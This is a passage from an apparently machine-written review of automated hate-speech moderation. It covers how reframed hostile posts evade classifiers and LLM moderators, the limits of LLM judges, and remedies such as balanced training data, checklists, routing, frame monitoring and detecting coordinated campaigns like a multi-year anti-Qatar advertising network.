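A different kind of policy-reading system outputs a choice or a probability directly, without writing out its reasoning. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two of these, Jev and Laya, on five sets of posts. One set divides Facebook's hate speech policy into 41 labels, so a system has to detect a violation and identify which rule the sentence breaks. Another uses the rules of individual Reddit communities. Such tests can expose a moderator that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason, for instance by removing a call for exclusion as a slur.

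Jev matched or beat specialised systems in several tests, and earlier moderation decisions helped it choose the right rule. Giving Laya earlier decisions often changed how many posts it flagged without making it better at telling violations from permitted posts. On reframed posts, an increase in flagging could look like better recall.

Other evidence suggests that a written policy can change a model's explanations more than its verdicts. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. Members of the affected communities had already labelled each post as using the word with hostility or reclaiming it, for example to express pride. No system reliably agreed with these labels, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black communities. Systems built for moderation had no clear advantage over general models.

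Chance and Chang then added explicit definitions of reclaimed and hostile use. Only systems that take their policy from the prompt could respond to these definitions, which affected their justifications more than their decisions. An LLM moderator could similarly start to mention "exclusion on grounds of cost" after a policy change while leaving up the same posts as before. A platform would have to compare decisions from before and after the change to detect this.

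More detailed instructions don't always help either. When Patel and colleagues added official examples to the definition of antisemitism, most of their models improved, but two did not. The definition is controversial, particularly its examples about Israel, so a model could follow it closely and still reach verdicts that many people reject.

### When a language model supplies the labels

The same weaknesses cause a different problem when a language model labels the texts in a test. In the replication that used GPT-5-mini as a judge, the model agreed with the original human labels on 86.4% of machine-written texts. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* reports 87.6% agreement on a sample of 900 new texts that people checked.

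The judge's agreement with people varied widely across texts, which the overall figure doesn't show. It disagreed with them on about 6% of the texts from one language model and 29% of those from another. Its F1 for recognising hate was 0.959 for texts about Christians but only 0.754 for texts about Asian people. If a benchmark used this judge for every label, a classifier could seem to perform worse on one group because the judge's labels for that group were less accurate.

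The German comments show how a judge could make a moderator appear to do worse on one frame than on another. People flagged 17 of the 51 comments about border control, while GPT-5.2 flagged 42, including all 17. If GPT-5.2's labels were the standard, a moderator that flagged exactly the same comments as people would have a recall of 40% (17 of 42) on border control and about 63% on welfare. A researcher might conclude that the moderator does worse on the border frame, although by the human standard it made no mistakes on either topic.

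Shared blind spots can reverse the ranking of two systems. In a hypothetical example, 200 reframed posts break the policy, and a judge labels 140 of them as violations but misses the other 60.

| | Caught among the judge's 140 | Caught among the other 60 | Recall by the judge's labels | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator A | 120 | 0 | 86% | 60% |
| Moderator B | 100 | 50 | 71% | 75% |

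Moderator A scores higher than Moderator B because it makes the same mistakes as the judge. Moderator B catches more hostility, but the benchmark counts 50 of its correct flags as false alarms.

*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* cites research in which labels from language models could not replace human labels but still ranked systems in a similar order. A judge with small, scattered errors may therefore be good enough to choose between two moderators that differ greatly. It would be much less suitable for measuring a gap of a few percentage points between the cost and fraud frames.

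A language model that labels ordinary hate speech accurately may still mislabel reframed posts. Its verdict can change with how a text is presented, even when the content stays the same. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that language models' high agreement with people in earlier tests didn't carry over to text in different styles. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which had language models rate social media comments for hate speech, similarly warns that high benchmark accuracy may not transfer to that task. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) cites research in which the choice of model and prompt substantially changed the labels and introduced both random and systematic errors.

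Researchers who use an LLM judge to test a moderator across frames should check the judge against human labels in every frame and report its false positives and false negatives separately for each. An overall agreement of 87% could be the average of 95% in a culture frame and 79% in a fraud frame. If the judge's error rates differ between frames by as much as the moderator's measured recall does, researchers can't tell whether the judge or the moderator caused the gap in recall.

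Using language models to label training data is easier to defend. In the German study, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, GPT-5.2 labelled nearly 26,000 comments for $28, while 3,800 human labels cost $316. Three of the four classifiers trained on the larger set did better on a human-labelled test than those trained on the human labels. However, these classifiers were also more confident when they were wrong. They made between 11% and 30% of their errors with confidence above 0.90, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. A platform that sends reviewers only the posts with low-confidence labels would therefore catch fewer of these classifiers' mistakes.

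## Making a moderation system hold across frames

Moderation systems misclassify reframed posts for different reasons, so a fix that works for one system may not help another. A classifier trained on few examples of hostility framed around fraud needs more varied training data. An LLM that flags every complaint about immigration already flags too much, and extra hostile examples would probably make the problem worse.

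Researchers have proposed remedies for five such failures: too little variety in the training data, reliance on superficial features, missing background knowledge, unstable criteria, and reading hostility into ordinary criticism. None of their tests changed only the frame. In several, they trained a system on one dataset and tested it on another. In others, they compared target groups or used a single dataset.

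A system can improve across datasets without improving across frames. Suppose a new dataset contains 90 hateful posts about religion and 10 about cost. A remedy raises recall on the religious posts from 60% to 80% but leaves recall on the cost posts at 20%. Overall recall rises from 56% to 74%, although the system is no better at catching hostility framed as cost.

### More varied training data

If a classifier misses fraud posts because its training data contains few of them, the obvious remedy is to add matched sets in which the same demand to expel [group] appears with every reason. The permitted controls matter as much as the violations, because if every training post about benefit fraud broke the policy, the classifier could learn to flag the subject itself. Using equal numbers of violations and controls in each frame removes that clue, and the platform should balance posts with and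 without a group term in the same way.

Calabrese and colleagues applied this principle to targets and insults. Their 364,000 synthetic training posts combine every target with every kind of attack equally often, so women are compared to parasites as often as immigrants are. The researchers deliberately included many implausible combinations to break the link between particular groups and particular insults. They then trained Google's Gemma-2-9B to mark threats, using either real posts or a similar number of balanced synthetic ones, and scored the resulting models with a form of F1.

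| Training data | Tested on real posts | Tested on balanced posts |
|---|---|---|
| Real posts | 73.8 | 56.6 |
| Balanced synthetic posts | 73.0 | 76.1 |

The model trained on real posts lost 17 F1 points when the usual combinations of target and threat disappeared. The other model did almost as well on real posts as the one trained on them. This test changed the dataset and the combinations of target and threat, but not the reason for the hostility. F1 also combines misses and false alarms into one score, so it doesn't show how many posts were wrongly flagged.

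That drawback can be substantial. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022) found that sexism and hate speech detectors wrongly flagged more permitted posts when trained on counterfactuals, which are posts edited to reverse their label. The training may have strengthened features such as identity terms without teaching the models to consider the surrounding context. The tests used difficult datasets and did not vary the frame. Matched sets for moderation could have the same side effect, so a platform that adds them should then measure false alarms in every frame.

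Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) provide the closest precedent for a held-out frame test. In *Checking HateCheck*, they trained models on part of the HateCheck suite and tested them on the rest. Accuracy improved on individual tests and identity groups that they had left out of training. But when they left out a whole class of related tests, accuracy fell on both that class and ordinary hate speech data. The models had generalized to similar tests while overfitting to HateCheck as a whole.

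These tests changed the kind of sentence or the target group. If changing the frame has a similar effect, training on cost and crime might help with fraud, which shares some vocabulary with both, but not with "Ukrainization". Developers should therefore hold out one frame that resembles the training frames and another that doesn't.

Varied training examples are cheaper to generate automatically, but they often vary in the wrong way. *PEACE 2.0* (2026), a tool for explaining and answering hateful messages, creates extra examples by replacing names, swapping synonyms or translating a message into another language and back. These methods all leave the reason for the hostility unchanged. *PersonaHate* varies the target, the imagined speaker and the language model that writes the post. Small models trained on its data came close to commercial LLMs on other datasets, so the approach helps when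 the dataset changes. *PersonaHate* could also vary the frame, but it would then need permitted posts in each frame too.

### Fine-tuned embeddings

A classifier trained on many fraud posts may still rely on a few abusive words. A better embedding can help. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, calculated so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, added a small classifier to embedding models built from large language models and trained both parts on labelled posts (fine-tuning).

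Their main training set is tweets from American extremist accounts, excluding explicitly hateful tweets. The table compares two of their models with LAHN, an earlier method based on a smaller language model. All scores are macro-F1. DynaHate consists largely of posts people wrote to fool a classifier.

| Model | Same dataset | SBIC | DynaHate | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAHN | 80.6 | 64.0 | 49.5 | 64.5 |
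| Jasper, fine-tuned | 81.7 | 73.7 | 63.9 | 80.8 |
| NV-Embed, fine-tuned | 81.2 | 77.0 | 72.6 | 84.8 |

The three perform almost equally on the original dataset, so a developer who tested only on that dataset would see little reason to use the larger models. On the other datasets, NV-Embed leads LAHN by 13 to 23 points. Some other earlier methods transfer better than LAHN, but NV-Embed still beats the best of them by about nine points on SBIC and DynaHate.

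The false alarm rates are available only for the original dataset. There, a classifier based on the smaller BERTweet model caught 82% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 21% of the others. NV-Embed caught 80% and wrongly flagged 14%, while Jasper caught 74% and wrongly flagged 10%. The new models reduced false alarms but missed more hateful tweets.

NV-Embed still relied on group terms. In a small test that changed only the group term, the same insult about intelligence scored 0.69 when it named Jews, 0.68 when it named Muslims, and 0.41 when it referred to "they". The lower score may be reasonable for a sentence on its own, since "they" could mean anyone, but it suggests that better embeddings won't solve the problem of indirect terms such as "the new arrivals". NV-Embed also tended to flag harmless tweets about immigration, though it confidently and correctly flagged hateful demands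 to deport immigrants. A platform that used it for reframed posts would need many permitted posts about immigration as controls.

### Supplying background knowledge

Some posts make sense only to people who know the local history. For example, to understand a complaint that Ukrainians will repeat what they did in Volhynia, a reader has to know about the wartime killings there. In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, Brook and Markov (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write a short factual background for each post, without telling it that the purpose was to detect hate. They then gave the post and the background to a small classifier.

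The best version converted the two texts into separate embeddings and joined them. It raised macro-F1 from 0.72 to 0.75 on the same collection of extremist tweets that Cheremetiev and colleagues used for training. Having the LLM rewrite the post to include the background lowered the score to 0.71. The training and test posts came from the same dataset, so the test did not change the target group or the frame.

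The background also caused new errors, although it corrected more than it caused, so the overall score rose. The classifier wrongly flagged 187 non-hateful posts that it had previously left alone, about 7% of the non-hateful posts in the test. One was a warning about the damage of joining a far-right movement. The background explained the movement's ideology, and the classifier apparently attributed that ideology to the post. The classifier also missed 158 hateful posts that it had caught before. Some of these were short and explicit, and several sentences of neutral explanation may have diluted the abuse.

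A different approach is to seek advice only on doubtful posts. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak, 2026) presents a system in which one LLM moderates posts. If it is unsure about a post, it consults a second LLM that represents the targeted community and draws on Wikipedia articles about that community. The moderator then makes the final decision. The researchers tested the system on 100 ToxiGen items for each of six groups: Black people, Asians, Jewish people, Muslims, women and LGBTQ people.

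| Method, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 42% | 2% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 59% | 5% |
| Moderator with community agents | 75% | 3% |

The system's recall was 33 percentage points higher than when the LLM was asked directly, and its false alarm rate was about one point higher. Compared with step-by-step reasoning, the system caught more hateful items and raised slightly fewer false alarms. Without the consultations, the moderator caught none of the hateful items about LGBTQ people, but this probably exaggerates the value of the advice, because the same LLM caught 43% of those items when asked directly. The moderator seems to have deferred decisions it could have made alone. Step-by-step reasoning is the fairer comparison, and the gain over it is about 16 percentage points.

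The test compared target groups within one dataset and did not vary the frame. Migrants were not among the groups. The system also has to identify the target before it can build the right adviser, so it may fail on a post about "the new arrivals". An agent based on Wikipedia is no substitute for the people it represents, who may know about accusations that no encyclopaedia has recorded.

Background knowledge will probably help more with historical accusations than with complaints about cost or fraud, because anyone can understand a claim that [group] lied to get benefits. The harder step with those complaints is following the argument to its unstated conclusion. Su and colleagues found that supplying the missing premise greatly increased detection.

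### A checklist instead of one verdict

An LLM asked whether a post is hateful may apply different standards to different posts. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) replaces that question with ten narrower ones. The LLM answers each without access to its other answers and never gives an overall verdict. A decision tree, a series of yes-or-no branches learned from labelled posts, then turns the ten answers into a decision.

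The table applies shortened versions of the questions to a post arguing that [group], a nationality, should be made to leave because they obtained their benefits by lying. The control reports that one man of that nationality was convicted of benefit fraud and calls for stricter checks on all claimants. The answers are an interpretation of the questions, not output from the system.

| Question | Fraud post | Control |
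|---|---|---|
| 1. Does it target people for a protected characteristic? | yes, their nationality | no |
| 2. Is it derogatory about them because of that characteristic? | yes, it calls them all liars | no |
| 3. Does it use slurs or negative stereotypes? | yes, a stereotype but no slur | no |
| 4. Does it dehumanise them or demonise them as a threat? | probably not, since it alleges dishonesty | no |
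| 5. Does it blame them for social problems or accuse them of wrongdoing because of their identity? | yes, of fraud | no |
| 6. Does it call for their exclusion or unequal treatment? | yes, it wants them to leave | no |
| 7. Does it threaten them or wish them harm? | no, leaving is not a physical injury | no |
| 8. Does it call for violence? | no | no |
| 9. Is the writer seriously endorsing a hateful message? | yes, nothing suggests quotation or satire | no |
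| 10. Would a member of the group reasonably feel attacked for their identity? | yes | possibly, because it mentions his nationality |

If the reason changes from fraud to culture, the answer to question 5 may become "no", because unfamiliar customs are not wrongdoing, but the answer to question 6 should stay "yes". A system that relies on question 6 would therefore be more likely to treat the two versions alike.

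The trees that Girón and colleagues trained relied mostly on other questions, especially those about dehumanisation, threats, slurs and stereotypes, endorsement, and incitement to violence. The fraud post meets only two of those five criteria. Blame and exclusion describe it best but had less influence, presumably because the abuse in the training data was more obvious. A tree trained on old examples can therefore bring back the weakness the checklist was meant to remove.

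A platform could instead write its own rule, such as flagging any post that gets a "yes" on questions 1, 6 and 9. Girón and colleagues avoided fixed rules because datasets define hate speech differently, but those differences matter less to a company with a single policy. The company would still need to adjust the questions to fit its policy. Under Meta's rules, for example, question 1 would have to distinguish a nationality from refugee status. One worked example in the prompts also treats a claim that an immigrant group commits more crime as scapegoating, which could cause false alarms in arguments about crime statistics.

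The checklist usually outperformed asking the same LLM a single question. With Gemma 3 27B, for instance, AUC rose from 0.61 to 0.80 on HateXplain and from 0.87 to 0.93 on HateCheck. The smallest model did worse with the checklist on two of the five datasets. The checklist also had an advantage in this comparison, because its prompts included worked examples and its tree was trained on labelled posts, while the single question had neither.

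Fine-tuning was a stronger competitor. When trained on a large and varied dataset, all eight fine-tuned language models had a higher average AUC on other datasets than their checklist counterparts. When trained on HateXplain, five of the eight models did better with the checklist. The largest difference was for Mistral 24B, which averaged 0.90 with the checklist and 0.66 with fine-tuning. A checklist therefore seems most useful to a platform whose training data is narrow.

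These tests changed the dataset but not the frame. AUC doesn't measure how many permitted posts the checklist would wrongly flag at a given threshold. The largest model took 2.7 seconds per post to answer the ten questions on a single graphics card, which is probably too slow for every post on a large platform but acceptable for doubtful ones.

### Sending easy and difficult posts to different models

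An LLM that looks for hidden meanings may find them in posts that have none. One proposed solution is to reserve deep analysis for posts that seem to need it. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first sorts posts into three categories. A small language model judges posts whose meaning is clear on the surface. For posts that allude to a particular target or event, an LLM writes an explanation to help a small model decide. Posts that depend on missing context go to a group of LLM agents, which follow written rules that they improved during training.

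The system was the most accurate of those tested on two English and two Chinese datasets, although its lead was sometimes small. It called an LLM about 0.7 times per post, compared with 2.5 for the most similar rival, and took 1.8 seconds instead of 6.4 on one English dataset.

The main benefit of routing shallow posts to a small model is lower cost. The results don't show that a simpler model prevents over-reading. When Wang and colleagues sent those posts to the LLM agents instead, accuracy rose on three of the four datasets, in one case from 82% to 89%, and fell on the fourth from 90% to 76%. The small model also made crude mistakes, such as flagging a profane compliment to a video game player.

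The researchers tested the system within one dataset at a time, did not control for framing, and reported accuracy and F1 but no false alarm rates. They also trained part of the system on the test posts, though without their labels, so it might do worse on later posts. A hostile post reframed as a calm complaint about housing costs may also look shallow and harmless, and the system would then send it to the model least able to follow the argument.

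Asking about the subject and the attitude separately, as in the study of German TikTok comments, is a simpler way to address over-reading and has better evidence behind it. GPT-5.2 still made many errors on border control, so this change also needs testing on permitted control examples in each frame.

### Responses other than removal

Even an improved system will be unsure about many reframed posts. A platform has options besides removing or ignoring them, and how much harm a false alarm does depends on which response the platform chooses.

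| Response | Most suitable for | Harm from a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | a clear violation, such as a stated demand to expel a nationality | a user loses a lawful post |
| Human review | a post whose target or conclusion is uncertain | reviewers lose time, and a decision may be delayed |
| Reduced distribution | borderline posts that repeat a hostile narrative | fewer people see a lawful post, possibly without its author knowing |
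| Fact-check label | a specific claim that evidence can refute | readers distrust a true claim |

Human review is the natural first choice for posts that imply their conclusions. Brook and Markov recommend it for high-impact decisions because the background an LLM writes may be false or defamatory. Reviewers should be able to see the thread and any background the LLM used, clearly marked as machine-written. Review is not a complete solution, because people also disagree about these posts and the queue can grow quickly. In the earlier example, lowering the threshold wrongly flagged 1,470 more posts.

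Reduced distribution suits a narrative that does harm through repetition, because platforms can limit its spread even when no single post warrants removal. Signals from accounts and networks may help to identify such campaigns. But because a demoted post stays visible, its author may never learn of the restriction and so can't appeal. Demoting every complaint about the cost of refugees would still restrict political debate, just less visibly than deletion. Platforms should therefore measure false alarms for demotion as carefully as for removal, and tell users when they demote a post.

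Fact-checking assesses whether a claim is true, not whether it is hostile. Suppose a post says that 80% of [group] claim benefits, and the official figure is 18%. A hate classifier would probably score the post about the same with either number, since the rest of the wording is identical. A hate rule would not normally forbid the false version either. A fact-check can correct the error by giving the right figure and its source.

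Correcting a false figure also leaves the subject open for discussion. Someone may have repeated the figure in good faith, and people who have already seen it elsewhere will learn nothing if the platform silently deletes one copy. The platform can apply the same standard to a false figure that flatters [group], which makes the correction easier to defend as impartial.

*Counter with Evidence!* (2026), a paper on generating replies to hate speech, similarly separates hate based on misinformation from stereotypes, conspiracy theories, dehumanisation and hate with no factual content. Its system searches the web for evidence only when a post makes factual claims. A search would not help answer a post that compares people to animals. *PEACE 2.0* can also retrieve passages from an authoritative source to support its explanations. Neither paper shows that labels change readers' minds, and a person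 should check any machine-written correction before a platform attaches it to someone's post.

When a post combines a false figure with a demand that [group] leave, correcting the figure is not enough. The demand may break the hate policy whether the figure is 80% or 18%, so the platform should assess the two separately. Fact-checkers can do little when a post uses accurate figures to support a hostile conclusion. In that case, the platform has to decide whether the conclusion itself is a violation.

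### Choosing a remedy and deciding when to stop

Before changing anything, a platform should confirm that the missed posts break its policy. If its rules allow people to call refugees fraudsters, the disagreement is with the rules, and training data won't resolve it. If the posts do break the policy, the pattern of errors across the matched sets suggests where to start.

| Pattern of errors | First remedy to try |
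|---|---|
| The classifier misses one frame, but catches it when training includes similar posts | matched sets and permitted controls in that frame |
| It misses mild posts in every frame, even when they name the group | fine-tuned LLM embeddings |
| It misses posts mainly when the group term disappears | the thread or other context that identifies the target |
| It misses posts that depend on local history | background information or a community adviser, on doubtful posts only |
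| An LLM gives inconsistent verdicts on posts that make the same demand | a checklist with a fixed rule based on the policy |
| It flags permitted criticism | separate questions about target and attitude, tested on more permitted controls |
| People can't agree on the correct label | human review, with no automatic removal |

The platform should then make one change at a time and repeat the whole test:

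1. Set a maximum false alarm rate for each frame before seeing any results.
2. Adjust the old and new systems to the same false alarm rate on the permitted controls, and compare their recall in each frame.
3. Repeat the comparison on a frame that the developers left out of training, and on versions without a group term.
4. Check that recall on ordinary explicit hate has not fallen, as could happen if the system overfits to the new examples.
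5. Run the system on recent posts without acting on its decisions, and have people check a sample of what it flags and what it leaves up.

A system with too high a false alarm rate in any single frame should not remove posts automatically, however much its recall has improved. The average across frames can hide this problem. A system that wrongly flags 2% of permitted posts about culture, cost and crime but 14% of those about fraud averages only 5%, yet it would remove about one in seven lawful posts about benefit fraud. It might still be useful for choosing posts for human review, if the reviewers can handle the extra work.

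If the new training data improves recall on fraud but not on a frame held out of training, the platform can still use the retrained system against the fraud narrative, provided the false alarm rate is acceptable. But it should not expect the system to catch the campaign after its next change of frame.

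## Finding new frames after deployment

A test that covers culture, cost, crime and fraud can't detect failures on a frame it doesn't include. A Swiss platform that fixed its list of frames before "density stress" became common could have reported steady recall for years while missing more and more of the campaign. A held-out frame test estimates how well a system would handle an unfamiliar frame, but it can't predict which frame a campaign will use next, so people have to keep reading new posts to find out.

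Software can reduce the number of posts people have to read to find new frames. A team collects recent posts and clusters those that tell a similar story, and a language model suggests a frame for each cluster. People then read samples from the clusters that are growing, decide which posts break the policy, and add both violations and permitted posts to the test.

A team that collects only posts its classifier flagged will mostly rediscover frames the classifier already catches. Searches for slurs or hostile hashtags have the same problem. A random sample of posts about housing, schools, benefits and policing is a better start, because it includes complaints about "the new arrivals" that contain no group term.

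### Labelling frames with a language model

In *Framing Migration*, Ghafouri, McNeil and colleagues (2025) used language models to label frames in British parliamentary debates. They collected 118,603 statements containing words such as "refugee" or "immigration". Their first list of frames combined Mendelsohn and colleagues' categories with suggestions from GPT-4o. A small model, Mistral 7B, then labelled statements and could propose a new frame if none on the list fitted. Experts reviewed and merged the proposals into a final list of 61 frames, much finer than the 15 categories of the policy frames scheme. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, used that list to label the relevant statements.

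One annotator checked the 342 labels that Qwen3 had given to 100 statements and found 89% of them correct. This is encouraging, but the check didn't count labels the model had missed. It also tested only labelling from a finished list of frames. A monitoring team depends on the earlier step, in which the model proposes new frames. Ghafouri and colleagues did that step only once and warn that it may overlook rare frames, which include every new frame when it first appears.

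The model was less reliable at classifying whether a statement supported or opposed migrants. With four possible answers (support, opposition, a mixture or neither), its agreement with one human annotator was 0.69 and with the other 0.35, where 1 is perfect. The two annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.42. A model's classification of a post's stance can therefore help decide what people read first, but it shouldn't be used as the label in the test.

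Some of the hardest statements resembled soft hate. In 1968 a member of parliament called for a fair deal for immigrants already in Britain, and on that ground argued for limiting how many dependants could join them. Both models classified this as a mixture. A second prompt, about what policy the speaker ultimately wanted, produced the answer "opposition", as it did for most of the mixed statements. This prompt is useful for separating a polite tone from a restrictive conclusion. But most hate speech policies permit people to argue for less immigration, so a monitoring team would still have to check each such post against the rules.

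### Grouping posts by who harms whom

Clustering posts by wording alone may put opposite narratives in the same cluster. Two posts about housing costs can share most of their words even if one is about [group] taking homes from residents and the other is about the council leaving [group] in unsafe homes.

Das, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Clustering Approach for Inducing Media Narratives*, dealt with this by recording the characters in each story. They used 2,000 American news articles on immigration and 2,000 on gun control. Software picked out pairs of events in which one seemed to cause the other, and a language model wrote a sentence describing each pair. A model also marked the characters as heroes, threats or victims. The clustering method then penalised any cluster that contained conflicting roles or stances. In simplified form:

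cost of joining a cluster = distance from its centre + penalty × number of conflicting stories in it

Suppose a post in which [group] are the threat is 0.25 from the centre of a cluster about unsafe housing and 0.30 from the centre of one about competition for homes. By distance alone, it would join the first. If the first cluster contains 20 stories in which [group] are victims, and each adds a penalty of 0.01, the penalised distance rises to 0.45 and the post joins the second cluster instead.

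People checked several stages of the process. In the intrusion test, they saw two stories from one cluster and one from another, and picked the odd one out. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Check | Immigration | Gun control |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences describing the events (average out of 4) | 3.3 | 3.49 |
| Characters, roles and stance (average out of 5) | 4.0 | 4.73 |
| Cluster summaries rated high quality | 94% | 96% |
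| Intruder found, clustering by wording alone | 86% | 75% |
| Intruder found, with penalties for conflicting roles | 83% | 85% |

One linguist rated the summaries as good, but rated only 50 for each subject. The penalties clearly helped with gun control. The result for immigration was slightly worse, though the difference may be due to chance. Das and colleagues note that they applied a weaker penalty for immigration and that their annotators agreed less on that subject throughout.

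When an article only hinted at a policy recommendation, the model sometimes invented a causal link. Soft hate also leaves its conclusion unstated, so a model might supply one that the writer never intended.

Neither study tested whether its method would detect a new frame early. The parliamentary study counted known frames by decade, and Das and colleagues treated their articles as a static collection. A monitoring team would have to add dates and count the posts in each cluster every week. It should also read posts that lie far from every cluster centre, because a method with a fixed number of clusters may assign a new story to an existing cluster.

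A team can measure early detection by testing the software on old posts. For example, it could feed in posts from 2022 in date order, without any information about the "Ukrainization" story, and record how many days pass before that story appears as a growing cluster. The number of irrelevant clusters that people have to read in the meantime is just as important, because they will soon stop reading the alarms if there are fifty a week.

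### When every post is permitted

Some campaigns never publish a post that breaks the rules. For example, a local page might share 50 accurate crime reports in a month, 45 of them about suspects from [group], in a town where police attribute one crime in ten to that group. The page's followers would get the false impression that [group] commits nearly all the town's crime, but a moderator who sees the reports one at a time would have no reason to act, because each one is permitted.

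*Hate speech toward migrants on a citizen reporting platform concentrates in neighborhoods* (Graells-Garrido, Opitz and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting where such patterns can build up: SOSAFE, a Chilean app on which residents report incidents to their neighbours and the authorities. The paper analyses 553,400 reports from Santiago in 2024. About 3.4% of them mentioned migrants, but the share was 10% for reports about public disorder, such as noise or street vending, and 0.2% for those about medical emergencies.

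A classifier flagged hate speech in 40.3% of the reports that mentioned migrants and 5.4% of the others, but only 15% of the reports it flagged were hateful. The researchers had hidden nationalities from the classifier so that it wouldn't rely on them, yet its false alarms still clustered in reports about migrants. The link also held in a more reliable check. In a random sample labelled by people who couldn't see the classifier's results, hate speech was 9.7 times as common in reports that mentioned migrants as in the others.

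The hateful reports were also concentrated in hotspots where recent migrants made up 35% of the population on average, compared with 7% in the areas with the least hate speech. This pattern remained when the researchers removed every report that mentioned migrants.

Graells-Garrido and colleagues conclude that systems that judge each report on its own may miss repeated links between migrants and disorder in one place, especially when each report reads like a routine complaint. This is a reasonable inference from the pattern, but they didn't test how many such links a moderation system would miss. They recommend periodic audits by area, and prompts that discourage users from mentioning nationality when it is irrelevant.

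An audit of this kind can justify a closer look, but it's a poor reason to delete individual complaints, because the noise residents reported may be real. SOSAFE's data also contain no user identifiers, so a hotspot could come from hundreds of residents or a handful of very active ones. A platform that knows which account wrote each post can tell these apart.

### Three years of anti-Qatar advertisements

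Paid campaigns leave more evidence than neighbours' complaints do. *Manufacturing the "Great Replacement"* (Jones and Dsouza, 2026) documents a paid campaign that ran from October 2023 to October 2026 and targeted 30 countries, mostly in Europe. The paper reports 533 million exposures, combining advertising impressions, platforms' reach figures and video views. One person may account for many exposures, so the total is not a count of people.

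The advertisements changed subject several times. Early ones in Europe urged the mother of Qatar's emir to help free Israeli hostages held in Gaza. Others soon called for boycotts of Qatari investments such as Harrods and the football club Paris Saint-Germain. Later ones claimed Qatar was "Islamising" Europe and presented Muslims and immigration as parts of the same threat. A separate set in Lebanon blamed Iran and Hezbollah for the war.

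The European material drew on the Great Replacement, a conspiracy theory in which a hidden elite replaces white Europeans with immigrants, particularly Muslims. Antisemitic versions often name the financier George Soros as the organiser, but this campaign named Qatar. A classifier that had learned to recognise the theory by Soros's name would have lost that cue, although the story about Muslims was much the same.

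The move from hostages to "Islamisation" resembles frame substitution if Qatar is the target, but the later advertisements also made a new accusation against Muslims in Europe. Hate policies generally protect religious groups but not governments, so a call to boycott Qatar and a claim that Muslims are invading Europe need different labels. Clustering that tracks the characters in a narrative might have caught the change when Muslims began to appear as a threat in advertisements about Qatar.

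Meta removed the first network in mid-May 2024. Jones and Dsouza published their first investigation in July, and Meta later disclosed that the operation had spent $1.2 million on advertising. Jones and Dsouza criticise Meta's report for leaving out the campaign's hostility to Muslims. According to Jones (2026), the advertisements reappeared in November 2024 under different page names, and by October 2025 they were running in large numbers on YouTube and TikTok as well as Meta. The researchers' archive shows how much of the advertising each platform carried during the three years.

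| Platform | Material in the archive | Recorded audience |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1,473 advertisements | reach of 94.7 million |
| YouTube | 189 videos on 15 channels | 132 million views |
| TikTok | 359 advertisements | reach of 72.2 million |

Jones's *Revealed* (2026) describes Facebook advertisements in Britain that urged the Princess of Wales in November 2024 to reconsider meeting the emir. A year later, pupils revising for school exams on a maths and physics website saw an advertisement that read "Save Europe. Stop Qatar" and linked to a YouTube video. The campaign continued after removal and after publicity. Dysinfluence's *Media Timeline*, which displays the researchers' archive by date, runs to 5 November 2026, a week after the report came out.

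Outsiders had less data on EU political advertising by late 2025. Google stopped publishing its report on these advertisements in September. Google's *Update to Political Content policy (September 2025)* asks advertisers to declare whether they intend to run EU political advertisements, which is little help against advertisers who conceal their identity. Meta left the EU political advertising market in October. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, expected at least six months without systematic transparency before a public EU repository could open.

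Clues from Jones and Dsouza's investigation suggest that at least some of the campaign's work took place in Israel. YAC News' *Covert campaign traced to Israel pushed the far right's "Great Replacement" myth* (2026) lists the main ones. Production files had Hebrew folder names and followed a Sunday-to-Thursday working week, and a Wikipedia editing session linked to the campaign exposed an Israeli internet address. These clues don't show that the Israeli government ordered or paid for the work, although the outlet's headline blames Israel outright. Jones and Dsouza put the total cost at between $5 million and $11 million and have not identified who paid.

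The replies didn't establish who was behind the operation. Meta said in 2024 that it did not know. A man in Vietnam told the researchers that he had sold his services to someone through Telegram. A Brazilian agency said it had sold its Google advertising accounts to a person on Facebook. It didn't name the buyer, who had since deleted their Facebook account.

### What accounts and payments reveal

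Some networks spread hostility to make money. *Hate for profit* (2025), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), an extremism research organisation, examined a commercial operation run from Sri Lanka that published anti-migrant material about the United Kingdom. Working with the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, ISD linked 89 Facebook pages and 39 groups with more than 1.6 million followers in total. One post drew almost 23,000 shares. Much of the material was AI-generated, and at least some of it broke Facebook's hate speech policy.

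An operation like this has no reason to keep using one frame. If complaints about hotels attract more clicks than complaints about religion, its owners can switch the same day. ISD didn't measure such switching, but the incentive to switch is a good reason to monitor the network as well as its current story.

Platforms can look for links that no single post reveals.

| Signal | What it may reveal | Possible innocent explanation |
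|---|---|---|
| Accounts: pages with different names share administrators or a login location | one operator posing as several local groups | a publisher runs several openly related pages |
| Payments: the same buyer funds apparently unrelated pages | a hidden sponsor | an advertising agency has several clients |
| Coordination: many accounts post the same video within minutes | an organised network | supporters share a party's new video |

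Each signal is weak on its own. Payment records can lead to an intermediary, as they did with the anti-Qatar campaign. The Japan Times (2024) reported that a Vietnamese outfit was placing hundreds of the campaign's Facebook advertisements, while a petition named an author and an organisation that didn't exist.

Linking posts can at least make decisions consistent. In Hungary, political advertisers ran one video in 30 nearly identical versions. EDMO's *The Houdini ads* reports that Meta later classified 21 as political and nine as non-political. If reviewers had handled the versions as one item, they would have needed only one decision.

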